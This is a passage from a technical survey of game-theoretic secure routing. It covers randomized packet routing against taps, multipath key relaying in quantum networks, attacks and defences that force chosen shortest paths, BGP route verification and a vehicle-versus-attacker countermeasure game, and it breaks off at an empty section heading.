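In the off-line game, the attacker picks one edge to scan before routing starts, and the routers don't know which. The attacker intercepts a known share p of the packets that cross it. If delay doesn't matter, this is the smuggler's game with packets in place of trips, and the best way to spread the packets is again a maximum flow with a capacity of 1/p on each edge. Bohacek, Hespanha and Obraczka (2002), in *Saddle Policies for Secure Routing in Communication Networks*, proved that this solution is an equilibrium, which the 2001 paper had only conjectured.

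The method also covers an attacker who takes over a router. It replaces the router on the graph with two nodes joined by a single edge that carries all the router's traffic, so an attack on the router becomes an attack on that edge.

Delay matters for most internet traffic, so Hespanha and Bohacek added a weight that favours short paths. An interception on the first hop carries a penalty of 1, one on the second hop 1 + ε, one on the third (1 + ε)², and so on. When ε is zero, only the chance of interception counts. As ε grows, the penalty rises faster with each hop, until the routers use only paths with the fewest hops.

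Suppose two paths share no edge, one with two hops and the other with four, and p is the same everywhere. The attacker does most harm on the last hop of either path, where an interception costs 1 + ε on the short path and (1 + ε)³ on the long one. The routers make the two targets equally attractive by sending (1 + ε)² times as many packets along the short path:

| ε | Packets on the short path | Average hops |
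|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99% | 2.0 |

The second column also gives the largest share of traffic that a single tap can capture. An operator can choose how much secrecy to give up for speed. At ε = 1, for example, one tap captures 80% of the packets instead of 50%, and the average trip is 0.6 hops shorter.

### An attacker at every router

In the on-line game, the attacker is present at every router and knows where the packet is. At each router, the attacker picks an outgoing edge to scan but can intercept only a limited share of the packets on it. An intercepted packet still arrives, but after an extra delay T, called the interception penalty. The routers try to minimise the average delivery time, and the attacker tries to maximise it.

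Each router's choice is then a small version of the two-road game from the start of this report. Each road leads to a neighbouring router, and its length is the time for that hop plus the expected time from the neighbour to the destination. The penalty is T times the share of packets that the attacker can catch. The router finds its probabilities by solving a small linear program with one variable for each outgoing edge.

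Each router needs to know only its neighbours' expected times, so the routers can solve the game together without a map of the network. Each starts with a guess, exchanges it with its neighbours, recalculates and repeats. Bohacek and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the correct values from any starting guess. This usually takes about as many rounds as there are hops across the network. An older protocol, RIP, spreads shortest-path distances in the same way. The off-line game, by contrast, requires a map of the whole network to solve, and its probabilities depend on where a packet started as well as where it is going.

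Bohacek and colleagues analyzed a ten-node example in which packets travel from node 7 to node 9 and the attacker can scan 10% of the packets at each node. When the penalty is close to 0, the packets take only the paths with the fewest hops, as in ECMP. At a penalty of 100, they reach their widest spread in the game. At 45, node 7 sends some packets through node 3 but none through node 10, although node 3 is no closer to the destination than node 10. Node 3 has many onward routes, while node 10 has only one.

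In a smaller example network, each hop takes one unit of time and the source has three neighbours. The first, called the near router, links directly to the destination. The second, the hub, can reach the destination in two hops through any of three other routers. The third, the corridor, also needs two hops but has only one route.

With a penalty of 45 and 10% scanning, a scanned edge costs 4.5 extra on average. A packet in the corridor has only one way to go, so the attacker always scans the right edge, and each hop costs 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. At the hub, the attacker has to guess among three edges and is right a third of the time, so that hop costs only 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The table gives the expected time from the source through each neighbour, before counting any scan on the first hop:

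| Next router | Penalty near 0 | Penalty 45 | Penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near router | 2 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Hub | 3 | 9 | 16.3 |
| Corridor | 3 | 12 | 23 |

When the penalty is near 0, the source sends every packet to the near router. At a penalty of 45, the detour through the hub adds 2.5 units, which is less than the expected penalty of 4.5, so the source divides the packets equally between the near router and the hub. The packets then take 10 units on average, while the corridor would take 12 even if nobody scanned its first edge. At a penalty of 100, the source still divides the packets equally between the near router and the hub.

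The corridor is not worthwhile at any penalty. Compared with the near router, it adds one hop and one certain scan, so the detour always adds one unit more than the penalty it might avoid. The same reasoning rules out node 10 in the larger example, because the path through node 6 is one hop shorter and also leaves no choice after the first hop.

Against the off-line attacker, who watches only one edge, the corridor is as useful as any other path. If delay doesn't matter, the source should send a third of the packets through each neighbour. The off-line solution for the ten-node network also generally uses node 10, which lies on one of the three independent paths.

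The share that the attacker can scan may differ between routers. An operator can set it higher for a router with weak security, which raises the expected time through that router and moves traffic elsewhere. An intrusion detector can raise the share gradually as evidence builds, so nobody has to decide early whether an attack is real.

A real attacker is unlikely to be present at every router. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that neither game models an attack realistically. They use the games to find routing probabilities that hold up against an attacker with limited resources.

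### What the simulations found

Bohacek and colleagues used a standard network simulator to test both games on the ten-node network. Every edge could carry 10 megabits per second and added a 20-millisecond delay. To measure security, they calculated the largest share of packets that an attacker could see by tapping one, two or three edges. The same share would be lost if those edges failed.

The off-line solution with ε = 0 was the most secure. It spread the packets evenly over three independent paths, so an attacker could see about a third of them with one tap and about two thirds with two. At ε = 100, packets essentially followed the route with the fewest hops, and an attacker could see all of them with one tap. The on-line solutions used at most two of the three paths, so two taps were enough to see every packet. Three taps were enough under any policy.

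Spreading the packets also let the network carry more data. At ε = 100, the network began to drop packets when the source sent about 10 megabits per second, the capacity of one path. At ε = 0, losses became significant only above 30 megabits per second. This gain depends on the other paths having spare capacity, which other connections would compete for on a busy network.

The drawback was delay, which rose as ε fell. The shortest route has two hops and takes at least 40 milliseconds, while the route through node 10 has three hops and takes at least 60.

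### Packets that arrive out of order

Routes of different lengths cause a more serious problem for TCP, the protocol that delivers much of the internet's data in order. When a packet goes missing, the receiver repeats its last acknowledgement each time a later packet arrives. After three repeats, the sender treats the packet as lost, sends it again and slows down. With random routing, packets on a short path overtake earlier ones on a longer path. This triggers the same repeated acknowledgements, so the sender keeps slowing down even though no packets were lost.

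In the simulations, TCP-SACK, a common version of TCP, was about six times faster at ε = 100 than at any other setting tested. TCP-PR, a modified version that treats a packet as lost only after a time limit has passed, did best at ε = 0. There it was faster than every other combination of version and setting, because it could use the capacity of all the paths. Random routing therefore needs a change to the software at both ends, or at least at the sender, as well as to the routers.

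Data centres have since made this kind of change to increase speed. ECMP can put several large connections on the same cable while others are idle, which is a particular problem when thousands of processors train an AI model together. Bonato, Ghalayini and colleagues report in *Ordered Chaos* (2026) that the industry is moving to packet spraying, which spreads the packets of one connection over many paths. In one method, described in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the switches still choose a path by a fixed calculation, but the sender changes one value in each packet's header so that the result varies.

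*Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) lists Nvidia and Alibaba among the companies that spray packets, while Google's Falcon protocol adapts its paths without spraying and Meta uses an improved form of ECMP. Packet spraying performed best among the existing methods in the paper's comparison. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced MRC, a multipath protocol that the company developed with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. MRC is already in large-scale production use, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*.

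Packet order is still a problem. Bonato and colleagues assign each connection's packets in turn to 16 streams, and each stream stays on one path until the sender moves it. Packets within a stream stay in order, so a gap means a packet was lost. In their tests, the receiver detected a lost packet in under 20 microseconds, compared with 60 to 80 for a method that waits for a timeout. From time to time, the sender moves the slowest stream to another path.

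None of these systems sets its probabilities to defend against an attacker. Spreading packets still limits how much traffic one tap can capture, and for that purpose a fixed rotation works as well as random choice, provided it sends the same share of packets down each path as random choice would. Unpredictability matters when an attacker wants one particular packet and can choose which path to tap.

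### Shared cables and other operators' networks

Two paths that look separate may run through the same cable. This happens easily in an overlay network, where ordinary computers relay traffic for one another and each "edge" may cross many physical links. Spreading packets over paths that all use the same cable gives no protection against a tap on that cable. It can still help if the attacker is more likely to take over one of the relaying computers. Spreading also helps when the shared part of the route is safer than the rest. *Game Theoretic Stochastic Routing for Fault Tolerance on Computer Networks*, by Bohacek, Hespanha and colleagues, gives the example of paths with the same secure first hop and separate, riskier hops after it.

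Random routing is harder between operators because an operator usually knows little about the layout of other networks, and other operators may prefer different paths. Bohacek and colleagues therefore saw its best uses inside a single internet provider, or in an organisation that buys connections from several providers and spreads its traffic over them.

Newer protocols make it easier for the endpoints of a connection to use several paths. *Managing multiple paths for a QUIC connection* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) specifies how one connection can use several paths at once under QUIC, a protocol that carries much of today's web traffic. The IESG, the steering group for internet standards, has approved the specification as a Proposed Standard. The specification does not set how an application should divide its traffic among the paths, so random routing is allowed but has to be implemented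 separately.

SCION, a protocol for routing between operators, offers a choice of paths and information about them. *Guidelines for QUIC Multipath over SCION* (van Bommel, Wirz and Zaeschke, 2026) discusses how to combine SCION with multipath QUIC. The combination would remove part of the obstacle, but only on networks that have adopted SCION.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption between the two ends of a connection is the first defence against eavesdropping, and it works even when every packet takes the same path. Bohacek and colleagues present random routing as an addition to encryption. Random routing helps when an attacker has stolen a key or has inside help. It also helps when the two parties exchange a new key over several packets, because a man in the middle then has to intercept packets on several paths.

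Encryption doesn't hide where a message came from. *Location-of-interest vs. Current-location Privacy in Multi-hop Communication* (2026) compares two ways of passing messages through a network. One always uses the same shortest path between two points, and the other chooses at random among all the shortest paths. Over 1,000 trials, random choice made it significantly harder for an eavesdropper to work out the sender's location, without adding hops. It didn't affect how well the places that senders asked about stayed hidden.

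Quantum key distribution lets two stations create a shared key over a fibre, but commercial links typically reach less than 150 kilometres. Over longer distances, some networks pass the key along a chain of relays, each of which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next hop. If the key follows a single path, an attacker who compromises one relay can therefore read the whole key.

The sender can split the key into random pieces and send one along each path, so that an attacker missing even one piece learns nothing about the key. This gives stronger protection than dividing a file among paths, where each tap reveals part of the contents. Haider and Khalique (2026), in *Multi-path Security in Quantum Networks with Trusted Nodes*, calculate the benefit when the paths share no relay. If each relay is safe with probability 0.9, a path with two relays is safe with probability 0.81, and one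 with three relays with probability 0.73. The longer path is less safe alone, but using both raises the chance that the key stays secret to about 0.95. Networks shaped like a line, star or tree gain nothing, because they have only one path between any two points.

A sender who doesn't know the network's layout can let each piece move at random from relay to relay, but this is much less effective than a planned mixture of routes. Petručeņa, Kozlovičs and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Oblivious Random-Walk Key Relaying in Quantum Key Distribution Networks*, simulated this on a 43-node version of GÉANT, a European research network. When each relay picked a neighbour at random, 98.3% of the pieces passed through a single compromised relay in the worst case. The best rule, which gives the relays a new random ranking for each piece, reduced this to 91.3%. Its routes averaged 8.7 hops even after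 loops were removed, compared with 4.7 for the shortest paths.

A sender who knows the map can do much better, for the same reason as the smuggler with several separate routes. Petručeņa (2026), in *Random-Priority Frontier Routing*, notes that a sender who picks at random among k paths with no shared relay avoids c compromised relays with probability at least 1 − c/k. With two paths and one compromised relay, that is at least one in two. The paper's best guarantee for the mapless rule is only one in 42 on a network of 43 nodes with one compromised relay.

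Sending pieces along random paths protects better than using a fixed set of paths when several relays are compromised. Three compromised relays may cover every path in the fixed set, while some randomly routed pieces still get round them. Petručeņa and colleagues compared the two methods on GÉANT, averaging over all placements of three compromised relays. Among pairs of stations that still had a safe route between them, the random method protected 99.98% and the fixed paths 90.56%. However, with the cautious settings used to reach 99.98%, the random method produced only about a hundredth as much secret key as a pair of fixed paths did from the same supply of link keys.

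## Attackers who make a chosen route look shortest

In the two-road game, a planner who saw the attack before leaving could avoid it by recalculating the shortest path. Recalculating can fail when the attacker wants the planner to take a particular route. For example, an attacker who owns a toll road could close a few other roads so that the toll road becomes the shortest route left. The planner would then choose it, because the harm on that route (a toll, a camera, a compromised router) isn't included in the edge lengths. This differs from shortest-path network interdiction, where the attacker tries to make the planner's best remaining route as long as possible.

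### Closing the right roads

Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2021) call this problem Force Path Cut in *PATHATTACK*. Each edge has a length and a removal cost. The attacker knows the whole graph, chooses a target path between two nodes, and tries to make it the only shortest path by removing edges within a fixed budget. The attacker therefore also has to break other routes of the same length.

Suppose five routes of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 km lead from a depot to a town, and the 13 km route is the toll road. The 10 km and 11 km routes share a bridge just outside the town, and the routes have no other road in common. Closing the bridge costs the attacker 3, and closing any other stretch of road costs 2. To make the toll road the shortest open route, the attacker has to block the three shorter routes but can leave the 15 km route open. Closing one ordinary stretch on each of the three costs 6,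 but the cheapest attack closes the bridge and a stretch of the 12 km route, for a total of 5.

### Why the problem is hard

Finding the minimum cut that separates two nodes is the problem from the smuggling game, and computers solve it quickly. Finding the minimum cut that separates three nodes from one another, known as 3-Terminal Cut, is NP-complete. Miller and colleagues prove that a fast method for every case of Force Path Cut would also solve 3-Terminal Cut quickly.

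Take a network whose edges have a total length of 100, and let each edge cost as much to remove as it is long. The task is to separate nodes A, B and C. Add three new roads: A to B with length 102, B to C with length 102, and A to C with length 203. Removing any of them costs more than removing the entire old network, so an attacker will leave them alone. Now ask the attacker to make the new road from A to C the shortest path between those two nodes:

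- Any surviving old route from A to C has a length of at most 100, which beats 203.
- Any surviving old route from A to B, followed by the new road to C, has a length of at most 100 + 102 = 202, which also beats 203. The same holds for an old route from B to C.
- Once the attacker has cut all these old routes, the only alternative is to take the two new roads through B, with a length of 204.

The attacker therefore succeeds only by cutting every old connection among the three nodes, and the minimum cut that does this is the solution to 3-Terminal Cut.

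Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *Attacking Shortest Paths by Cutting Edges*. Unless P = NP, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the lowest-cost attack on every network, even when all edges have the same length and the same removal cost. These results concern the worst cases, so an attacker may face a much easier network.

### How PATHATTACK finds a cheap attack

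The PATHATTACK algorithm treats Force Path Cut as a set-cover problem, in which the aim is to cover every item on a list with as little effort as possible. The items are the routes no longer than the target, and removing an edge covers every route that uses it. Good approximate methods for set cover already exist, but the list of routes can be enormous. A network of ten nodes with a direct link between every pair has 109,600 indirect routes between any two nodes.

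PATHATTACK therefore starts with an empty list and adds a route only when it gets in the way. In the depot example it works like this:

1. The shortest route is 10 km, so it goes on the list. The cheapest way to break it is to close an ordinary stretch, for 2.
2. With that stretch closed, the 11 km route is shortest and joins the list. The algorithm now chooses its closures afresh. Closing the bridge breaks both routes for 3, while separate closures would cost 4.
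3. The 12 km route is now the shortest. Adding it to the list brings the total cost to 5.
4. The toll road is now the shortest route, so the algorithm stops. The 15 km route never joins the list.

If every edge in the ten-node network has length 1 except the direct link, which is the target and has length 10, an attacker can find the best attack by considering only the 64 routes with two or three hops.

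PATHATTACK chooses which edges to remove in one of two ways. The greedy version repeatedly removes the edge that breaks the most listed routes for its cost. With n routes on the final list, the total cost is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible, or about 5.2 times for 100 routes. The other version solves a linear program in which edges can be partly removed, then uses the fractions as probabilities for choosing which edges to remove. If every fraction is 0 or 1, the attack has the lowest possible cost.

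### Results on synthetic and real networks

Miller and colleagues tested the algorithm on five kinds of synthetic network, with about 160,000 edges each, and on seven real networks. The real networks ranged from the power grid of central Chile, with 444 edges, to one with more than 8.3 million. The attacker's target was the 100th, 200th, 400th or 800th shortest path between two nodes, so at least 99 other routes were initially as short or shorter.

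In more than 20,000 runs, the linear-programming version found the minimum-cost attack over 98% of the time. In 99% of runs, the number of routes on its list was at most 5% of the number of edges. The 2022 paper reports a lower success rate, over 86%, from more than 16,000 runs. Those runs included two more kinds of synthetic network and treated the links in two of the real networks as directed.

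The baseline was a simple method that repeatedly finds the shortest route and removes the edge on it with the lowest removal cost. PATHATTACK had a substantially lower total removal cost on random networks, on networks with a few highly connected hubs, and on a map of internet networks. On grids and road networks, the simple method was already close to the best possible, so PATHATTACK reduced the cost only slightly, and it took about ten times as long. An attacker on a road network therefore gains little from using PATHATTACK, and a defender can't rely on the difficulty of the problem for protection.

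The 2022 paper also covers an attacker who wants traffic to use one edge or node and doesn't care about the rest of the route. These versions of the problem are just as hard to approximate. The obvious method is to target the shortest path through the chosen edge, but this can require far more cutting than necessary. If that path contains an easily cut edge that many competing routes also use, the attacker has to leave it in place and break those routes one by one. In most of the experiments on targeting a node, though, the obvious method required no more cutting than the attacks found by a much slower search, with grids and road networks again the main exceptions.

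All these attacks leave longer routes open, so they capture every trip only if the planner always picks the shortest route. If the depot's drivers take the 15 km road on half their trips, the toll road gets only the other half. To make the chosen road unavoidable, the attacker has to close every route that avoids it. *Planar Network Diversion* (2025) studies this problem. The attacker has to close more roads, but there is a fast exact method for any network that can be drawn without edges crossing. Many road maps nearly meet this condition.

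### Publishing slightly wrong distances

Most drivers choose a route from the distances on a map or in an app, so an operator who controls those figures can use them to make an attack more expensive. If the operator in the depot example lists the toll road as 15 km instead of 13, it ties with the real 15 km route, so the attacker has to close that one too. The attack now costs 7 instead of 5, and an attacker with a budget of 6 gives up. Drivers going from the depot to the town are unaffected because they still take the 10 km route. Drivers who need the toll road for other journeys may take a longer route to avoid it. An attacker with a budget of 7 still attacks, and closes one more road than before.

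Miller, Shafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defense Against Shortest Path Attacks*, model this as a leader-and-follower game. The operator leads by publishing the lengths. The attacker sees them, works out the cheapest attack, and carries it out if the budget allows. The operator knows the attacker's method but has only probabilities for the target path and the budget. The operator's cost has three parts:

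- the average distance that users really travel
- a penalty for the gap between published and real distances, which can be heavier for understating a trip than for overstating it
- the probability that the attack succeeds, multiplied by the harm it would do

In a zero-sum version, the operator first minimizes the chance of an attack and only then the cost to users. This version is NP-hard because it contains the knapsack problem of choosing items with enough total value and as little weight as possible. In the proof, the target path is a chain of short links, each with a longer detour beside it. If the operator raises a link's published length to match its detour, the cost to users rises and the attacker has to close the detour. Suppose closing three detours would cost the attacker 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and the corresponding changes to the map would cost users 2, 3 and 4. If the attacker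 has a budget of 6, the operator should change the links beside the first two detours, which raises the cost of an attack to 7 and costs users 5.

The PATHDEFENSE algorithm looks for a good defense by raising the published lengths of edges one at a time. It simulates the attack on each possible target path and finds the shortest route that the attacker would leave open. It then considers raising the length of an edge on the target path just enough to make the path tie with that route, which gives the attacker one more route to break. It tries all such changes, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of an attack, and repeats.

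The tests used synthetic networks of 250 nodes and four real ones. The algorithm typically reduced the probability of an attack to less than one in a million, and the cost to users rose by less than 5% in over 87% of cases. Doubling the attacker's expected budget slowed the algorithm down but led to a similar final cost. Miller and colleagues also compared it with a cruder defence that makes every possible target path look longer than any other route. The table gives the operator's total cost with eight possible target paths between the same two nodes:

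| Network | PATHDEFENSE | Crude defence |
|---|---|---|
| Internet networks | 26.9 | 102.6 |
| US airports | 11.2 | 19.7 |
| UK metro stops | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Random graph | 22.6 | 24.4 |
| Contacts at a conference | 22.9 | 23.5 |

Each network has its own units, so the figures can be compared only within a row. PATHDEFENSE had another difficulty on the metro, which has few alternative routes. Passengers can't avoid the altered links, and the cost of misleading them rose sharply after about 100 steps.

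The algorithm has no performance guarantee, and the operator needs a reasonable idea of which paths an attacker might want. The defence also works only while users trust the published distances, which an attacker may try to corrupt. *PRADA* (2024) studies attackers who feed false demand data to a navigation service to make it misdirect drivers. A defence based on trusted recommendations reduced the harm to the targeted roads and the wider network.

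### False shortcuts between internet operators

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately operated networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which destinations they can reach and through which other networks. According to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026), these messages carry no proof that they are genuine. A dishonest operator can therefore make a route look short without closing any other routes.

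According to *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013), a network typically prefers routes through customers, who pay it, then routes through peers, which exchange traffic with it for free, and finally routes through providers, which it has to pay. Among routes of the same kind, it picks the one that crosses the fewest networks. An attacker can exploit this by falsely claiming to be directly connected to the destination.

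The main defence in use checks only the end of the path. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed route origin authorisation, which names the network allowed to announce that block. Other networks can then reject an announcement from anyone else. This stops an attacker from posing as the destination but not from posing as its neighbour. The check still helps against a false neighbour, because the false path is one network longer than the destination's own announcement. Lychev and colleagues simulated this attack on a map of 39,056 networks. With origin checks alone, at least 60% of networks kept a legitimate route, averaged over all pairs of attacker and destination.

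Path verification goes further and checks every step. In BGPsec, the standard version, a path counts as verified only if every network on it has upgraded. For years, a network that upgrades will therefore often have to choose between a long verified path and a short unverified one. Lychev and colleagues compared three rules for that choice, drawing on a survey of 100 operators, some of whom did not answer the question:

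| Rank of a verified path | Operators who favoured it | Networks with a legitimate route, at most | Gain for content providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 10% | about 100% | at least 26 points |
| Below business ties but above length | 20% | 89% | at least 9.4 points |
| Below business ties and length | 41% | 75% | at least 4 points |

The third column gives the upper limit for any set of upgraded networks, compared with 60% for origin checks alone. The last column comes from a simulated rollout among large providers and their smallest customers, with 17 big content providers also upgraded. The rule operators liked best gives the least protection, since it lets a short false path beat a long genuine one. Ranking verification above length but below business ties often fails too. In one example, an upgraded web-hosting company had a verified route through a provider it paid,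 but switched to the attacker's false route because that route came through a peer. If verified paths always rank first, this switch can't happen unless the attacker is already on the verified route.

A longer verified path can also harm networks that have not upgraded. In another example, a Polish internet provider had a genuine route of three hops and a false one that appeared to have five. When the network above it upgraded and moved to a longer verified path, the genuine route grew to six hops, and the Polish provider switched to the false one. This cannot happen if networks rank verification below path length. Lychev and colleagues found that such harm was less common than cases in which an upgrade protected a neighbour. They recommend that all networks use the same ranking, because mixed rankings can leave traffic stuck on unintended routes after a link fails and recovers.

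*Secure Inter-domain Routing and Forwarding via Verifiable Forwarding Commitments* (2023) proposes FC-BGP, a later design that gives some protection even when only part of a path has upgraded. With the top 0.5% of networks upgraded, it protected 18% more paths than BGPsec.

Origin authorisations now cover almost 60% of all address blocks announced on the internet, according to *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025). *Routing security in APAC* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts valid routes at 60.3% worldwide, up about six points in a year. A further 37.7% had no authorisation to check against, and 2.0% conflicted with one. The 60% baseline in Lychev and colleagues' simulations assumes that origin checks are in place everywhere, so the real internet is less well protected than that.

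Few networks have begun to protect the rest of the path. A newer kind of record lists a network's providers, which helps other networks spot implausible paths. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) counted such records for 556 networks at the end of 2025, up from 87 a year earlier. By comparison, 52,661 networks appeared in origin authorisations.

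## A vehicle that can defend itself, on graphs of up to 14 points

An internet operator can check a route announcement before sending traffic along it, but a delivery drone or self-driving car also has to judge information while moving. An attacker may alter the messages it receives from other vehicles and roadside equipment, or fool its sensors into detecting obstacles that don't exist. The vehicle can verify what it receives, for example by asking roadside equipment to confirm an obstacle, but each check takes energy and time.

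In most of the games so far, the modeller supplies a number for the harm done on an attacked edge. Banik and Bopardikar (2020), in *Secure Route Planning Using Dynamic Games with Stopping States*, instead calculate it from a small game that the vehicle and the attacker play along the edge. They then use the results in a second game over whole routes, and compare its solution with a shortest-path baseline on random graphs of 4 to 14 nodes. They extended the work in a 2022 journal article. Banik's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Modeling in Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems*, presents the later results, including a change to the costs of the edge game.

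### One edge, stage by stage

The vehicle crosses each edge in stages, and a longer edge has more of them. At every stage, the vehicle chooses whether to switch on its countermeasure, and the attacker chooses whether to attack. Neither sees the other's current choice, but both know what happened at earlier stages. In the main example, one stage costs the vehicle:

| | Attacker strikes | Attacker waits |
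|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure on | 30 | 30 |
| Countermeasure off | 70 | 10 |

Travel alone costs 10. Using the countermeasure raises the cost to 30 whether or not the attacker strikes, and an attack without the countermeasure costs 70. If the attacker strikes while the countermeasure is on, the countermeasure permanently disables the attacker and the game on that edge ends.

A vehicle does poorly if it follows a fixed habit. Over six stages, never using the countermeasure would result in a loss of 420, because the attacker would strike every time, while always using it would result in a loss of 180, because the attacker would wait.

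The best mixture comes from starting at the last stage and working backwards. At the last stage, any chance of leaving the countermeasure off invites an attack and raises the average cost above 30, so the vehicle keeps it on and pays 30. At an earlier stage, let V be the expected cost of the stages still to come and y the probability that the vehicle uses the countermeasure:

- If the attacker strikes, the vehicle pays on average 30y + (70 + V)(1 − y). The first term has no V because the game ends when the vehicle catches the attacker.
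- If the attacker waits, the vehicle pays on average 10 + 20y + V.

These are equal when y = 60/(60 + V), and the expected cost from this stage on is V + 10 + 20y. With one stage still to come, V is 30, so y is 2/3 and the cost is 53.3. Setting V to 53.3 gives a cost of 73.9 for three stages, and so on. The attacker strikes with probability 20/(60 + V).

| Stages left | Countermeasure on | Attack | Expected cost | Cost with no attacker |
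|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% | 30.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 67% | 22% | 53.3 | 20 |
| 3 | 53% | 18% | 73.9 | 30 |
| 4 | 45% | 15% | 92.9 | 40 |
| 5 | 39% | 13% | 110.7 | 50 |
| 6 | 35% | 12% | 127.8 | 60 |

An attacker caught at the start of a long edge loses every later chance to do harm, so it rarely attacks there, and the vehicle rarely needs to use its countermeasure. Banik and Bopardikar show that the probabilities of attack and defence at the first stage both shrink towards zero as the edge gets longer.

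The attacker adds a penalty of 43.9 to the cost of a three-stage edge and 67.8 to that of a six-stage edge, so doubling the length raises the penalty by only about half. According to Banik and Bopardikar's approximate formula, the penalty on a long edge grows roughly with the square root of the number of stages, while the travel cost grows in proportion to the number of stages.

### What the later version changed

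The 2020 calculation includes no cost for the rest of the edge after a vehicle catches the attacker, although the vehicle still has to travel it. Banik's thesis adds the travel cost of the remaining stages. When the vehicle catches the attacker with one stage left, the total cost is then 40 instead of 30, which raises the expected cost of a two-stage edge from 53.3 to 55. The expected cost rises from 73.9 to 77.6 for a three-stage edge and from 127.8 to 138.2 for a six-stage edge.

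The thesis also lets the attacker survive a set number of detections before the vehicle disables it. The expected cost rises considerably with that number. The vehicle uses the countermeasure more often at the start, and the attacker strikes less often at any given stage.

In another version, the vehicle learns what the attacker did only when it uses the countermeasure. This suits an attacker who fakes obstacles and must keep up the deception once it starts, because a car that appeared and then vanished would reveal the attack. Banik solves this version with a linear program and finds the same expected cost as when the vehicle sees everything, apparently because the vehicle's lack of information and the attacker's inability to stop offset each other. The players' probabilities are quite different, however.

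Banik tested this version with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. In simulations on an open floor, fake obstacles pushed the robot off its planned course, and it slowed down whenever it asked the infrastructure for confirmation. Its average travel time was close to the prediction. In a second scenario, a fake trailer appeared ahead of the robot on a single lane. The simulated times again matched the prediction, but the physical robot was slightly faster. Banik attributes the difference to stage costs that were not quite constant, probabilities computed in advance and noise in the robot's motion. These tests support the edge game but not the route game, since the robot had only one route.

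### One long edge or two short ones

In the route game, the vehicle picks a route and the attacker picks one edge, without seeing each other's choice. If the route includes the chosen edge, the two play the edge game there. The vehicle incurs only the travel cost on every other edge of its route.

The smallest example has three nodes. A direct edge of six stages joins the start to the destination, and another route goes through the third node on two edges of three stages each. Both routes cost 60 with no attacker. With the 2020 edge costs, the vehicle pays:

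| | Attack on the direct edge | Attack on either short edge |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle takes the direct edge | 127.8 | 60 |
| Vehicle takes the two short edges | 60 | 73.9 + 30 = 103.9 |

This is the two-road game from the start of the report with a detour of zero and penalties of 67.8 and 43.9. The vehicle should take the direct edge with probability 43.9/(67.8 + 43.9), or about 39%, and its average loss is 86.6. The attacker strikes the direct edge 39% of the time and each short edge 30% of the time.

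Banik and Bopardikar, however, report that the vehicle is more likely to take the direct edge. That result would follow if an attack on one short edge imposed the attacked cost on both. The bottom right cell would then be 147.8, and the vehicle would take the direct edge about 56% of the time. The paper's formula for a route under attack adds up the costs of its edges, and its notation could be read either way. But the paper defines an edge's cost as the value of the edge game only if the attacker chose that edge, and as the travel cost otherwise. By that definition, the direct edge is the less likely choice.

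The figures in Banik's thesis agree, although its text still describes the direct edge as likelier. Its diagram gives probabilities of 0.3786 and 0.6214. With the thesis's edge costs, counting only the attacked edge's cost gives the direct edge a probability of 0.3786, while counting the whole route's cost would give it 0.55. The attacker targets the direct edge more often than any other single edge, but the vehicle should take the two short edges on most trips, because dividing the journey into separate edges limits the harm one attack can do.

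### How costs and distances change the choice

The share of trips on the direct edge changes little when the costs change. The table applies both versions of the edge game to the three-node example, changing one cost at a time and charging only the attacked edge:

| Cost of one stage | Direct edge, 2020 version | Direct edge, thesis version |
|---|---|---|
| Main example (30, 70, 10) | 39% | 38% |
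| Undetected attack costs 45 | 41% | 39% |
| Undetected attack costs 150 | 37% | 36% |
| Travel costs 0 | 38% | 38% |
| Travel costs 24 | 41% | 36% |

Both works report that a higher loss from undetected attacks makes the vehicle avoid the direct edge slightly more, but they disagree about travel cost. Banik and Bopardikar found that a higher travel cost pushes the vehicle towards the direct edge, and explained this as the vehicle trying to arrive in as few stages as possible. The thesis reports the opposite. The results differ because the 2020 version counts no travel cost after a capture. A capture therefore saves the vehicle the travel cost of the remaining stages, and the saving is largest on long edges when travel cost is high. The effect reverses when the travel cost of those stages is included.

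Distance matters much more. If the two short edges keep their three stages each and the 2020 costs apply, the vehicle always takes a direct edge of two stages, because that edge costs at most 53.3 and the other route costs at least 60. The vehicle takes the direct edge on half its trips if that edge has three stages, 45% if it has four, 39% if it has six and 33% if it has ten. From eleven stages upwards, it never takes the direct edge.

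Banik and Bopardikar describe this effect inconsistently. They write that a vehicle is more likely to choose a route with many more stages than the others, but also that it leaves the shortest path for alternatives made up of short edges. The calculation supports only the claim about short edges.

### The shortest-path baseline

The baseline in these comparisons is not an ordinary shortest path, because its edge costs already allow for the attacker. It has three steps:

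1. Give every edge the cost it would have under attack.
2. Run Dijkstra's algorithm with these costs to choose a route.
3. Find the edge on that route where a single attack would cost the vehicle most, and record the route's total cost under that attack.

On a sparsely connected graph of ten nodes, the baseline chose the direct edge from node 1 to node 10. In the game's solution, the vehicle was most likely to go from node 1 to node 4 and then to node 10. The attacker was most likely to strike the edge from 1 to 4 and least likely to strike the direct edge. Banik's thesis has a similar example, in which the most likely route goes through node 2 and the direct edge is again the attacker's least likely target.

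The three-node example shows how the baseline can choose the direct edge. It counts every edge on a route as attacked, so the two short edges total 2 × 73.9 = 147.8 and the direct edge, at 127.8, looks better. But an attacker with a single attack can hit only one of the short edges, which makes that route's total 103.9. The baseline therefore overestimates the totals for routes with several edges, and may miss the best fixed route as well as the best mixture.

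### Results for 4 to 14 nodes

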